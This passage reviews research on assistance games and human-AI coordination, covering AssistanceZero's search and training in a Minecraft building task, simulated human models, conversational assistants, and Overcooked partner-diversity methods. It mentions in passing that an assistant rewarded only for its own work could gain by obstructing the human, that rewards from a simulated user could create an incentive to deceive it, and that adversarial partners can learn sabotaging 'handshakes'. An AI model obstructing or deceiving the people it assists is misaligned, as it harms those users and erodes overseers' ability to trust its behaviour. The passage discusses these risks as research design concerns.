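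Several changes helped a little. Removing the network's memory of earlier steps raised the assistant's share to 2.2 per cent, and rewarding it only for its own blocks raised this to 3.5 per cent. Adding a training signal for choosing the right material brought it to 7.2 per cent, with 191 human actions. This was the best result among the 21 combinations of such changes that Laidlaw and colleagues list. The worst was minus 14.4 per cent, because the assistant did more damage than good. They also tried making the PPO network predict the blueprint as a side task, but the best version didn't use this. Prediction seems to have been of little use to PPO, which couldn't plan with it.

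If the assistant is rewarded only for its own blocks, the two players no longer share a reward. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the human from acting and then doing the work itself. If a wall needs ten more blocks, the assistant would earn 5 by laying half of them, but 10 by keeping the human away and laying them all. Under the shared reward it earns 10 either way, so it gains nothing by obstructing the human, though a shared reward may not make it a teammate.

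A person will also lay fewer blocks if the assistant keeps them from reaching the wall, so fewer human actions are a sign of help only if the house still gets built. With the best PPO variant, the pair finished slightly more of the house than the human model did alone, so there is no sign that the assistant obstructed the human model on balance.

### How AssistanceZero predicts and plans

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, an algorithm that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search. Before each move, AlphaZero simulates many sequences of moves, which requires the state each move produces and the reward it earns. In chess, the rules determine both. In the building game, the next state also depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict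 the human's action and the blueprint, and the search uses these predictions in place of the missing information.

The network takes in the history $h$ of the game so far and has four outputs:

- The policy output, $\pi^{\phi}(a^{\mathbf R}\mid h)$, gives a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- The value output, $\hat V^{\phi}(h)$, estimates the total reward still to come.
- The goal output, $\hat p^{\phi}(\theta\mid h)$, gives the probability of each block type in every cell of the finished house.
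- The human-action output, $\hat p^{\phi}(a^{\mathbf H}\mid h)$, gives the probability of each action the human might take next.

The goal output predicts each cell separately, which avoids listing $10^{400}$ houses but loses some information. If the house is either all stone or all wood, the output can give each cell an even chance of being stone or wood, but it can't express that all the cells must match. This doesn't matter for the reward of a single step, because each player can change only one cell at a time. The network can also revise its predictions for a whole wall once the human places the first stone block.

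Each simulation starts from the current position. The search picks the assistant action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a)+c\,\pi^{\phi}(a\mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1+N(h,a)},$$

where $Q(h,a)$ is the average return that earlier simulations found for $a$, $N(h,a)$ is the number of times they tried it, and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours actions that have done well so far, and the second favours actions that the policy output rates highly but the search has rarely tried. The algorithm then draws a human action at random from the human-action output, works out the resulting state and adds both actions to the history, giving a new history $h'$.

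Next it estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted goals. The reward splits into a part for the assistant's action, $R^{\mathbf R}$, and a part for the human's, $R^{\mathbf H}$:

$$\hat R=\sum_{\theta}\hat p^{\phi}(\theta\mid h)\,R^{\mathbf R}(s,a^{\mathbf R};\theta)+\sum_{\theta}\hat p^{\phi}(\theta\mid h')\,R^{\mathbf H}(s,a^{\mathbf H};\theta).$$

The second sum uses the later history because the human knows the blueprint, so the human's move is evidence about what belongs in the house. The assistant's move adds no such evidence. The simulation continues until it reaches a position the search hasn't visited. The value output then estimates the reward from the rest of the game, and the algorithm adds the result to the averages for every action along the way. After all the simulations, the actions that the search tried most often get the highest probabilities.

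For example, using invented numbers, say the human is adding a row of stone to the top of a wall, and the assistant could place a stone two cells further along. The goal output gives that cell a 0.7 chance of being stone and a 0.3 chance of being empty, so placing the stone is worth $0.7-0.3=0.4$. The human-action output gives a 0.6 chance that the human will fill the cell in between and a 0.4 chance that the human will walk away. In one simulation, the human fills the cell. Given the new history, the network predicts a 0.95 chance that the human's block is correct, so that block is worth $0.95-0.05=0.9$. The estimated reward for the step is $0.4+0.9=1.3$. If the value output estimates the rest of the game at 5.0, the simulation records $1.3+0.95\times5.0=6.05$ for placing the stone, using the training discount factor of 0.95.

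Further simulations let the search compare placing the stone now with waiting. Considering only this cell and two steps, the chance that the assistant's cell should be stone rises to 0.9 if the human fills the cell in between and falls to 0.4 if the human walks away. An assistant that waits will place the stone only in the first case, when it is worth 0.8, so waiting is worth $0.95\times0.6\times0.8\approx0.46$. An assistant that places the stone now gains 0.4. If the human then walks away, it can break the block for an expected gain of $0.6-0.4=0.2$, which adds $0.95\times0.4\times0.2\approx0.08$. Placing the stone now is therefore slightly better, at about 0.48. If blocks could not be removed, placing the stone now would be worth only 0.40, and the assistant should wait.

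How quickly an assistant should commit to a guess therefore depends on how easily someone can undo it. In the gridworld game of *MindZero* (2026), a helper must work out which two coloured blocks its partner wants to put together. It can't help much if it guesses late, but if it guesses early and is wrong, it can waste a lot of effort on the wrong goal before changing course.

### What the network learns from

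The training process alternates between playing games with this search and adjusting the network to reduce a loss, a number that measures its errors. For a stretch of $n$ steps, the loss is

$$\begin{aligned}L(\phi)=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[&\lambda_{1}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_t^{\mathrm{search}}\,\|\,\pi^{\phi}(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)+\lambda_{2}\big(\hat V^{\phi}(h_t)-G_t\big)^2\\&-\lambda_{3}\log\hat p^{\phi}(\theta\mid h_t)+\lambda_{4}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat p^{\phi}(\theta\mid h_t)\,\|\,\hat p_t(\theta)\big)-\lambda_{5}\log\hat p^{\phi}(a_t^{\mathbf H}\mid h_t)\Big].\end{aligned}$$

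$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The first term moves the policy output towards the search's action probabilities, so the network gradually learns to choose good actions without searching. The second term compares the predicted value with $G_t$, the discounted reward that followed.

The third term penalises the network for giving the true blueprint a low probability. If a cell should be stone, giving stone a probability of 0.7 adds about 0.36 to the penalty before weighting, while a probability of 0.3 adds about 1.20. The training program can compute this because it has the blueprint, even though the assistant doesn't. The fifth term does the same for the human's actual next action.

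The fourth term compares the current goal prediction with $\hat p_t(\theta)$, the prediction the network made when it first played that part of the game. Laidlaw and colleagues added it because the network tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently. Without this term, the assistant's share of the building fell from 25.2 to 18.1 per cent in a small test, though with margins of about 5 points on each figure. Removing the network's memory had a much larger effect, reducing the share to minus 0.6 per cent. Memory had not helped PPO, but AssistanceZero evidently needs the history of the game to predict the house.

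Training covered about 8 million steps of play, and the assistant ran 100 search simulations before each move. For the tests, Laidlaw and colleagues cut this to 20, roughly what a consumer graphics card could run in real time.

The resulting assistant built 27.0 per cent of the house with the cloned human model, compared with 7.2 per cent for the best PPO variant. Human actions fell from 200 to 158, and the pair finished 79.8 per cent of the house instead of 70.8. With the search switched off, the policy output alone built 27.3 per cent, so the assistant needed search only to learn how to help. The score doesn't show whether the policy output still relies on predictions of the partner or on habits learned from them.

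### Eight simulated humans

An assistant that works well with a simulated human may still work poorly with a real person, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. They had only 18 recorded games by five people. In half, the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. The models cloned from human play were trained on the solo games, the assisted games or both.

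Two other models, trained with PPO and AlphaZero, learned to maximize reward when building known houses. The remaining three used piKL, which combines imitation with planning. It searches a tree of possible actions for reward, but uses a clone's probabilities to guide which actions it tries, so the result stays close to human play. Laidlaw and colleagues set the constant that balances the two so that the model built about as fast as a person, since lower values made it too fast and higher values too slow.

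They scored the models on how well they predicted real people's actions and how quickly they built. They measured prediction by cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the action the person took. Lower scores are better. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual, the best score in the table, 1.89, corresponds to a typical probability of about 15 per cent, and the worst, 12.24, to about one in 200,000.

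| Human model | Prediction error, person alone | Prediction error, person with helper | Share of house built alone in 5 minutes | In 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| Clone, solo games | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 58% |
| Clone, assisted games | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 71% |
| Clone, all games | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL, solo games | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 82% |
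| piKL, assisted games | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 92% |
| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward-maximising models built almost the whole house in the time that people took to build less than half of it, but they predicted people's actions very poorly. The clones predicted people best but built too slowly. They may make small mistakes that lead to situations missing from the recordings, where they make larger ones. The piKL models were slightly less accurate than the clones and built at close to human speed.

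Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight in cross-play, for 100 games per pairing. In most pairings, the human model took fewer actions than it did alone, and the house was at least as complete. Assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the reward-maximising models did worst. Laidlaw and colleagues used the piKL model based on all 18 games for their remaining experiments.

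With that model as the partner, they compared AssistanceZero with two other ways of training an assistant. The pretrained assistant works like autocomplete for code. It learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 games generated by a clone, with the blueprint removed. It acts only when it is confident in its prediction. The fine-tuned assistant is the pretrained one after further training to copy the experienced player who had helped in the recorded games.

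| Assistant | Human actions | Share of house built by assistant | House completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | 90.0% |
| Pretrained | 240 | 2.3% | 89.8% |
| Fine-tuned | 241 | 2.9% | 90.4% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 92.6% |

AssistanceZero cut the simulated human's work by about 27 per cent, while the other two assistants barely reduced it. The pretrained assistant shows that an agent may achieve little by predicting its partner's next action and doing it first. Unlike that assistant, AssistanceZero also predicts the finished house and chooses actions for their effect on the joint score.

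The comparison somewhat favored AssistanceZero, which had trained with the same piKL model used in the test, so only the houses were new. The fine-tuned assistant had learned from recordings of a person helping real people, and only nine recorded games contained a helper. Laidlaw and colleagues searched 540 combinations of training settings for it, but no choice of settings makes up for so few examples. The results show that training in the assistance game worked far better than copying a very small set of demonstrations, but not how well copying would do with thousands. In a later trial with 16 people, the AssistanceZero assistant again reduced the human's work.

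### What a partner who never plans for a team leaves out

During training, AssistanceZero is close to a best responder, and this is enough to produce behaviour that looks a lot like teamwork. Suppose a person starts a roof and then leaves to work on a wall. The first few blocks make the rest of the roof predictable, and the human-action output predicts that the person will work on the wall next. The assistant gains most by continuing the roof, so the two divide the work without having agreed to.

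Corrections work in a similar way. If the assistant has built a wall one block too high and the human breaks one of the top blocks, the network lowers the probability that the others belong there, so breaking them has a positive expected reward. Laidlaw and colleagues saw the assistant do this with real people. The behaviour is useful and probably pleasant to work with, but prediction and a shared reward are enough to produce it.

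The simulated partner, a piKL model, on the other hand, searches for its next action as if the assistant will do nothing. So it never leaves the roof for the assistant to finish, or builds one corner first to make the design clear. It does react to what is on the grid, for instance by breaking a wrong block. The clone that guides its search also learned partly from people who had a helper, so it may have copied some of their habits.

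Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show what an assistant can fail to learn from such a partner. In their example, a human and a robot take turns building a squat or a tall shape from four blocks, and only the human knows which. After the first two blocks form a stack, the squat shape needs the next block at the side. The tall shape needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot assumes that the human is "solipsistic", building as if alone and so choosing at random between two equally good moves.

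Suppose that the robot starts out 75 per cent sure of the tall shape, and the human, who wants the squat one, puts a block at the side. The robot expects this move every time from someone building the squat shape and half the time from someone building the tall one, so its new probability for the squat shape is

$$\frac{0.25\times1}{0.25\times1+0.75\times0.5}=0.4.$$

The robot still assigns the tall shape a higher probability and puts the last block on top. If the human had put a block on top instead, the robot would have added one at the side, which would also have finished the tall shape. Whenever the robot starts with a probability above two-thirds for the tall shape, the human cannot stop it from building the wrong thing. Assuming a more rational human doesn't help, because both moves are equally good for someone building alone.

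The problem disappears if the robot expects the human to take its inferences into account. Such a human would put a block on top to ask for the tall shape, so a block at the side clearly means the squat one. Critics have argued that a robot that expects deliberate signals may do worse with people who aren't sending any. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot still gives people more control, because it responds more readily to what they do.

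The Minecraft assistant is in a better position than the robot in this example because its games are long, each block adds evidence about the human's goal, and the human can break a wrong block. But training did little to encourage it to treat the human's moves as messages. Laidlaw and colleagues list understanding "pragmatic communication", or reading more into an action than its literal content, among the assistant's behaviours. They show the assistant digging a foundation, which could be an example, but a builder who expects no help also draws the outline first, so the outline may not be a message.

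The simulated results therefore leave most of the behaviours in the earlier table untested. The partner never proposes a better joint plan, the blueprint never changes during a game, and neither player can call the project off. The games gave assistants no occasion to show a capacity for joint planning and did not penalise them for lacking it.

Changing the partner would test the first of these directly. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a theoretical version in which both players learn over $T$ rounds, and the goal $\theta^{(t)}$ can change from one round to the next. They measure the pair by its regret, which is how far it falls short of a fraction $\alpha$ of what the best joint policy would have earned:

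$$\alpha\max_{\pi_{\mathbf H},\,\pi_{\mathbf R}}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(\pi_{\mathbf H},\pi_{\mathbf R};\theta^{(t)})-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(\pi_{\mathbf H}^{(t)},\pi_{\mathbf R}^{(t)};\theta^{(t)}).$$

A best responder trained with a poor partner would score badly here, because its results are compared with what the two could have achieved together. It can look perfect when compared only with other replies to that partner. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give learning algorithms for both players whose average regret shrinks towards zero when $\alpha$ is $1-1/e$, or about 63 per cent. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

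In their method, the human's algorithm plans for both players and carries out the human's part. It rarely changes the plan, which gives the assistant time to catch up. The assistant needs only a general learning algorithm that can keep up with occasional changes in the human's policy. So the pair can come close to the best joint plan that anyone can efficiently compute, with only the human reasoning about the team. Even a high score on this stricter measure wouldn't prove that the assistant was reasoning about the team.

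### Assistance games for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues suggested that assistance games could also train chatbots. Messages would replace moves, a written description of a task would be the hidden goal, and a language model would play the user. Several groups tried parts of this idea in 2026. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, define an assistance game played in conversation. They say that existing solvers, including AssistanceZero, can't handle natural language, where there is no fixed grid of cells to predict. Their method, REVOIR, has a language model suggest possible intentions behind a request and weight each by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question and estimates how much that answer would improve the assistant's next action. The assistant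 asks only if the estimated gain exceeds the penalty for asking.

On a household planning task with simulated users, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for an assistant fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR often found no benefit in asking first. Similarly, the assistant in the worked example should place the stone at once because it can break it later. REVOIR asks questions by predicting a fixed user model and choosing the best reply, as AssistanceZero does with blocks, even though asking what someone wants may look considerate.

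The choice of human model matters in conversation too. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained assistants with different simulated users, whose intentions were hidden from the assistants. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and another was a model fine-tuned on real users' messages. Other language models scored the training conversations, and 283 people then compared the finished assistants. The assistant trained with the role-player learned to score higher with that partner, but people preferred this assistant to the untrained one only 51 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. Suh and colleagues think that role-played users are too predictable, whereas people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated.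 Using a larger model as the role-player didn't help.

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed that a separate judge that knows the task should decide whether the assistant succeeded, so that the assistant couldn't earn reward by fooling the simulated user. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports better assistants, with less computing, when the reward comes from the simulated user instead of an outside judge. That may be worthwhile for performance, but it could bring back the incentive to deceive that the separate judge was meant to remove.

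*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) drops the hidden goal and instead trains coding assistants to increase the user's influence over what happens next, without assuming anything about what the user wants. Such an assistant might write routine code and leave the important choices to the programmer. In Minecraft, a comparable assistant might clear the ground and stop there, because building a wall would decide part of the design for the user.

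## Overcooked agents tested with unfamiliar partners in simulation

An Overcooked agent doesn't have to guess a blueprint, but it does have to work with partners it doesn't know. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts over 700 papers on zero-shot coordination in Overcooked, nearly all about preparing an agent for a wider range of partners. This line of work began with an experiment on agents that had trained only with agents like themselves.

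### Habits that only the copies share

Carroll and colleagues trained some agents with copies of themselves and others in a population of three networks that played with one another. The program repeatedly replaced the worst network in the population with an altered copy of the best. They trained another agent with the cloned cook. Then they paired each agent with the proxy human, the clone they had kept back for testing, on each of the five layouts.

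The agents from self-play and from the population scored very well with their training partners. With the proxy human, they struggled to match even a plain clone of human play, while the agent trained with the cloned cook did much better. Some of the drop was unavoidable, because the proxy human is a weaker cook than a trained agent. To see how much, Carroll and colleagues trained one more agent with the proxy human itself. Write $\pi$ for the self-play agent, $\pi_P$ for the proxy human and $\pi^{*}$ for the agent trained with it. The drop then splits into two parts:

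$$J(\pi,\pi)-J(\pi,\pi_P)=\big[J(\pi,\pi)-J(\pi^{*},\pi_P)\big]+\big[J(\pi^{*},\pi_P)-J(\pi,\pi_P)\big].$$

The first bracket is the part of the drop that comes from having a weaker partner. The second is the part that comes from playing in a way that doesn't suit this partner. The second part was substantial, so the proxy human's poor cooking can't explain the whole drop.

After watching the games, Carroll and colleagues tentatively suggested that the agents had learned habits that worked only with copies of themselves. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot. When the partner started filling the bottom pot, the agent waited for soup from the top one. In Coordination Ring, the agents usually relied on everyone moving in one direction and kept bumping into a partner who came the other way. The agent trained with the cloned cook used both pots. It kept to the shorter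 path when carrying a dish to a finished soup, but tended to follow its partner's choice of route when carrying onions.

They also tested a planner that works much like a team reasoner. At each step, it computes a nearly optimal plan for both cooks, makes its own first move, and replans after observing the partner's move. The computation was feasible on only two layouts. The planner outscored the self-play agents when paired with a copy of itself, but its score fell drastically with the proxy human. Much of the loss seemed to come from planning for a partner that moved optimally, when the proxy human was much slower.

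So an agent can plan for both players and still do badly with an unfamiliar partner. Predicting the partner didn't guarantee success either. A planner that knew exactly what the proxy human would do performed well, but one that used the other clone to predict the proxy's moves often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game.

### The lever game and other-play

Coordination Ring mixes the choice of a direction with the skill of getting around a kitchen. The lever game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* isolates the choice. Matching on any of nine levers pays 1, and matching on the tenth pays 0.9. Suppose that two agents from separate training runs each pull the tenth lever with probability $q$, and otherwise one of the nine with no way of knowing which the other prefers. Their expected payoff is

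$$0.9\,q^{2}+\frac{(1-q)^{2}}{9}.$$

Self-play leads to $q=0$, so two agents that have not trained together earn 1/9 on average, or about 0.11. If both pull the distinctive lever, they earn 0.9, about eight times as much.

A varied set of training partners wouldn't fix this. In a large population of self-play agents, about a ninth will settle on each of the nine levers. An agent trained with them scores about 0.11 on average by pulling any of the nine, and nothing by pulling the tenth, because none of its partners pull it. An agent that learns the best response to this population therefore never learns to pull the tenth lever.

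Other-play changes the training partner instead. In each practice game, the program shuffles the partner's labels for things that the rules treat as interchangeable, so that the partner's "lever three" may be the agent's lever seven. If $\phi$ is a random relabelling of this kind, the agent looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J\big(\pi^{1},\phi(\pi^{2})\big)\right],$$

where $\pi^{1}$ and $\pi^{2}$ are the two players' parts of the policy. An agent that always pulls lever three now matches its partner one time in nine. The tenth lever is interchangeable with no other, so the shuffle leaves it alone and it still pays 0.9.

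This resembles team reasoning, though asking which combination of levers is best doesn't help at first, since nine combinations tie at 1. The answer becomes clear when the players consider only options that they can tell apart without labels:

| | Partner pulls one of the nine | Partner pulls the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| **Player pulls one of the nine** | 0.11 | 0 |
| **Player pulls the tenth** | 0 | 0.9 |

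This is a Hi-Lo game, and a team reasoner would choose the tenth lever. A best responder would too if it thought its partner was more than about 11 per cent likely to do so. *Other-Play* considers which learning rule designers, such as rival makers of self-driving cars, should all adopt if they can't consult each other. According to its proof, if one designer uses other-play, the other can't do better than to use it too, and no other stable pair of rules scores higher. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* calls this proof informal and defines a class of games without labels in which researchers can test such claims rigorously.

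The designers do the team reasoning, if that is the right name for it. The trained agent has only learned a best response to shuffled versions of itself, and people had to tell the program which things were interchangeable.

Other-play has been tested more thoroughly in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Out of a maximum score of 25, self-play agents averaged 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs. One agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but another took it to mean "play your second". Adding other-play raised the average with agents from other runs to 15.32. Training the agents instead to predict which of their own cards were playable, a task unrelated to relabelling, did slightly better, at 17.65, and the two together reached 22.07.

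Choosing between two equally good directions around a kitchen is similar to choosing between two identical levers, except that a cook can see which way the other is walking and step aside. An Overcooked agent can therefore learn to adjust to a partner during the game, if doing so helps it perform well with its training partners.

### What each training scheme assumes about partners

Most later methods train an agent in two stages. The first stage builds a population $\mathcal P$ of partners, and the second trains the agent to do well with them on average:

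$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_P\sim\mathcal P}\left[J(\pi,\pi_P)\right].$$

The agent is still a best responder, and the methods differ mainly in what they put into $\mathcal P$.

Fictitious co-play, which DJ Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, assumes that a stranger will resemble some self-play agent at some level of skill. As *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the method trains several self-play agents with different random starts and network designs, and saves each one before training, about halfway through and at the end. The learner then practises with all the saved versions, so its partners include beginners as well as experts. But all these partners are trained towards the same goal. In the tomato kitchen of *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming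 Humans Are Biased*, tomato soup takes many extra moves, so every self-play agent learns to cook onions and the learner never practises with a partner that prefers tomatoes.

Maximum-entropy population training rewards the partners for acting differently from one another as well as for making soup. It assumes that strangers are competent but varied. Hidden-utility self-play, the method of *Assuming Humans Are Biased*, gives each partner a private reward on top of the points for soup. It assumes that people's quirks resemble small private rewards for events in the game. *CooT* uses partners of this kind, including one that loses reward for staying on the same tile, one that gains reward for it, and one that gets a large penalty for taking dishes from the dispenser. COLE, a method from 2023, instead gives the learner more practice with the partners it works with worst.

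Researchers can get more variety by training partners to score well with themselves and badly with everyone else. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can go wrong. Partners can learn a "handshake", such as an odd series of opening moves, and sabotage the game for anyone who doesn't return it. These partners count as highly varied, but the learner gains little from practising with them.

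Their own method, GOAT, starts with a generative model, a network trained on records of successful cooperation that can produce new partners in the same style. A second network, the adversary, searches for partners that expose the learner's weaknesses. It can choose among the partners that the model generates, but it can't change the model, which keeps it from inventing saboteurs. The adversary looks for high regret, which in this method means

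$$J(\pi_P,\pi_P)-J(\pi_P,\pi_C),$$

the partner's score with a copy of itself minus its score with the learner $\pi_C$. Suppose that one partner scores 200 with its copy and 60 with the learner, while another scores 20 with its copy and nothing with the learner. An adversary that wanted the lowest joint score would choose the second, a hopeless cook. GOAT's adversary chooses the first, where the regret is 140 instead of 20, because that partner can clearly cooperate and the learner has something to learn from it.

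Training with a more varied population doesn't necessarily make a learner better with unfamiliar partners. Zhang and colleagues presented eight partners from each method with the same recorded situations and measured how much their action probabilities differed, on a scale where zero means that all eight act alike. The average was 0.43 for CoMeDi, which trains partners to be incompatible with one another while trying to prevent sabotage. It was 0.34 for maximum-entropy populations, 0.31 for fictitious co-play and 0.30 for Zhang and colleagues' own method, whose learner nevertheless scored highest. In the Forced Coordination layout, two of the maximum-entropy partners differed by only 0.005, so the learner was practising with two nearly identical partners.

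Another line of work changes the agent but not its partners. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues split the agent into a manager, which picks the next sub-task, such as placing an onion in a pot, and a worker, which carries it out. They argue that an agent that controls every step can learn oddly specific habits, such as holding an onion until its partner stands on a particular tile facing a particular way. Their agents beat the corresponding ordinary agents by at least 18 per cent with unseen simulated partners. The comparison is fair in that both agents in each pair trained with the same type of partner for 48 hours on the same hardware. But one of the three test partners acted at random, and the best way to play with such a partner is to do everything alone. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, worry that agents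 structured this way may develop skills that differ in ways unrelated to the partner, so they add a reward for skills that stay consistent across partners who behave alike.

### Newer agents that adjust to a partner

*CooT* treats each partner as a new task to learn from examples. It first trains 36 pairs, each consisting of a partner with a private reward and an agent that learns the best response to that partner. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, is then given records of one pair's games at a time and trained to predict what that pair's best responder would do in a new situation. With an unfamiliar partner, the transformer uses the record of their last five games together to predict the best response and acts on that prediction, without further training.

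The table shows average returns with unseen partners. The clone copies the same best responders, but without the record of earlier games. The last row gives the return as a share of what an agent trained specifically for each partner would get.

| Layout | Clone | Maximum-entropy population | Hidden-utility self-play | CooT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 26.2 | 40.3 | 41.1 | 38.3 |
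| Coordination Ring, several recipes | 9.0 | 16.6 | 29.4 | 46.0 |
| Counter Circuit | 10.8 | 1.9 | 21.4 | 28.3 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 108.8 | 127.4 | 134.0 | 129.5 |
| Bothway Coordination | 99.0 | 22.8 | 55.0 | 101.9 |
| Average | 50.8 | 41.8 | 56.2 | 68.8 |
| Share of best response | 40% | 30% | 44% | 57% |

CooT's advantage comes from three of the five layouts. In Bothway Coordination, where the cooks work in separate zones, the clone did almost as well without information from earlier games. In Counter Circuit, CooT earned only 30 per cent of what a best responder would have earned.

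The comparison between CooT and hidden-utility self-play is nearly even, because both learned from the same partner population, though hidden-utility self-play also received extra rewards for intermediate steps. The maximum-entropy agent was at a disadvantage because the test partners, like that population, had private rewards, and it had trained with a different kind of partner. CooT played 50 games in a row with each partner and improved mostly in the first 15, so the averages partly measure learning over repeated games rather than success at first meeting. But memory of earlier games isn't enough on its own. Two other methods that used it scored below ordinary hidden-utility self-play on average, including PACE, which rewards an agent for working out which partner it has.

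When the experimenters replaced CooT's partner with one that had a different private reward, CooT took one to six games to reach its usual score with the new partner. This matches how a best responder should adjust to a change of plan, according to the earlier table of behaviours.

CooT's partners have fixed habits, but a person who notices that the agent always heads for the tomatoes may start fetching tomatoes too. If both keep adjusting, they can end up swapping plans indefinitely. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) trains agents for partners that adapt, one level at a time. The lowest level consists of hand-written cooks that ignore their partner. Level-one agents learn to work with these cooks, and a level-two agent learns to work with the level-one agents, which adapt to it. Each level is frozen before the next begins, so an agent and its partner can't develop private conventions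 together. The test kitchen has three recipes that each need ingredients from both cooks, and the pair plays five games in a row.

Agents trained together in the usual way succeeded in every game with their training partners but in only 18.75 per cent of games with unfamiliar partners. Some pairs failed even though both agents had settled on the same recipe. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues then trained six agent designs both in levels and by their original methods. With unseen level-one partners, success rates were 35 to 63 per cent under the original training and 68 to 92 per cent under training in levels. The two versions of each design can be compared directly because they faced the same partners, but the designs can't be ranked against each other because each had partners of its own design. The test also favours training in levels, because the partners were new individuals of exactly the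 type this training had prepared the agents for.

In a second kitchen, where partners could make only some of the recipes, the level-two agent of Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues succeeded 77 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 41 per cent for the other designs. Only their agent had trained in levels for this test, so the gap is weak evidence of which part of the method helped.

A level-one agent waited for its partner to reveal a recipe, committing second in 85.5 per cent of games. The level-two agent, which had trained with partners that wait, committed first in 79.6 per cent. In the second kitchen, it would pick up an ingredient and hold it. Partners that could use the ingredient fetched the matching one after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 for the others, and the agent often switched recipes when the ingredient turned out not to suit. The agent didn't have to be given a concept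 of leading to do this, though a person who behaved the same way would seem to be taking the lead and asking a question. Going first is the best response to partners that wait, and a quick test is worth the time when their abilities are unknown.

*Other-Play* reports that similar training in levels failed in Hanabi and points out that it would also have to fail in the lever game. NestRL avoids the problem partly because its designers write the bottom level by hand, without private codes, and partly because the agents can watch each other and play several games. In the lever game, too, a player who could see their partner reach for a lever wouldn't need the distinctive one to coordinate.

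### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar states

All of these methods are based on the assumption that an agent fails with strangers because it is used to other partners. Carroll and colleagues considered a simpler explanation, that the agent meets situations it never trained on. For example, an agent trained with a copy of itself that always walks clockwise never comes face to face with another cook in a corridor. When this happens with a new partner, the agent may choose a useless action. If this explanation is right, the agent needs practice in more situations, whoever the partner is.

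Carroll and colleagues thought that unfamiliar situations probably did not fully explain the failures. Their population agents should have met more situations than the self-play agents but failed in much the same way, and their planner, which can handle any situation, also did badly with the proxy human. They proposed testing this further by training one agent on many layouts, so that it could no longer rely on habits suited to a single kitchen.

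Others later ran that test. According to Zhang and colleagues, Kunal Jha and colleagues found in 2025 that an agent trained only by self-play, but on a stream of computer-generated kitchens, could work with new partners and in new kitchens. In *OvercookedV2*, also from 2025, Tobias Gessler and colleagues argue that much of the apparent coordination problem in the old layouts comes from unfamiliar states. When they included in training the kinds of states that an unknown partner might bring about, separately trained agents coordinated successfully. They concluded that the original layouts are a poor test of zero-shot coordination and built a new version of the game in which the cooks don't all have the same information.

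Private conventions don't disappear entirely, though. Zhang and colleagues found that among self-play agents that had each trained on many kitchens, some preferred to set off clockwise from one corner of Coordination Ring and others anticlockwise. In a simpler game, where two players earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two goals, such agents coped well with new goal locations but did worse with new partners. In the lever game, agents that haven't trained together fail even though they never meet an unfamiliar state. Both explanations probably hold, with unfamiliar states mattering more in the old kitchens and conventions mattering more where several solutions are equally good.

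In Zhang and colleagues' method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, the learner practises with many partners in many kitchens. It also learns to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what the partner does. In the two-goal game, when both the partner and the locations were new, this learner scored about twice as much as self-play agents trained across many locations. On the five original Overcooked layouts, it had the highest average score with agents from other training runs and with a model trained to imitate human play.

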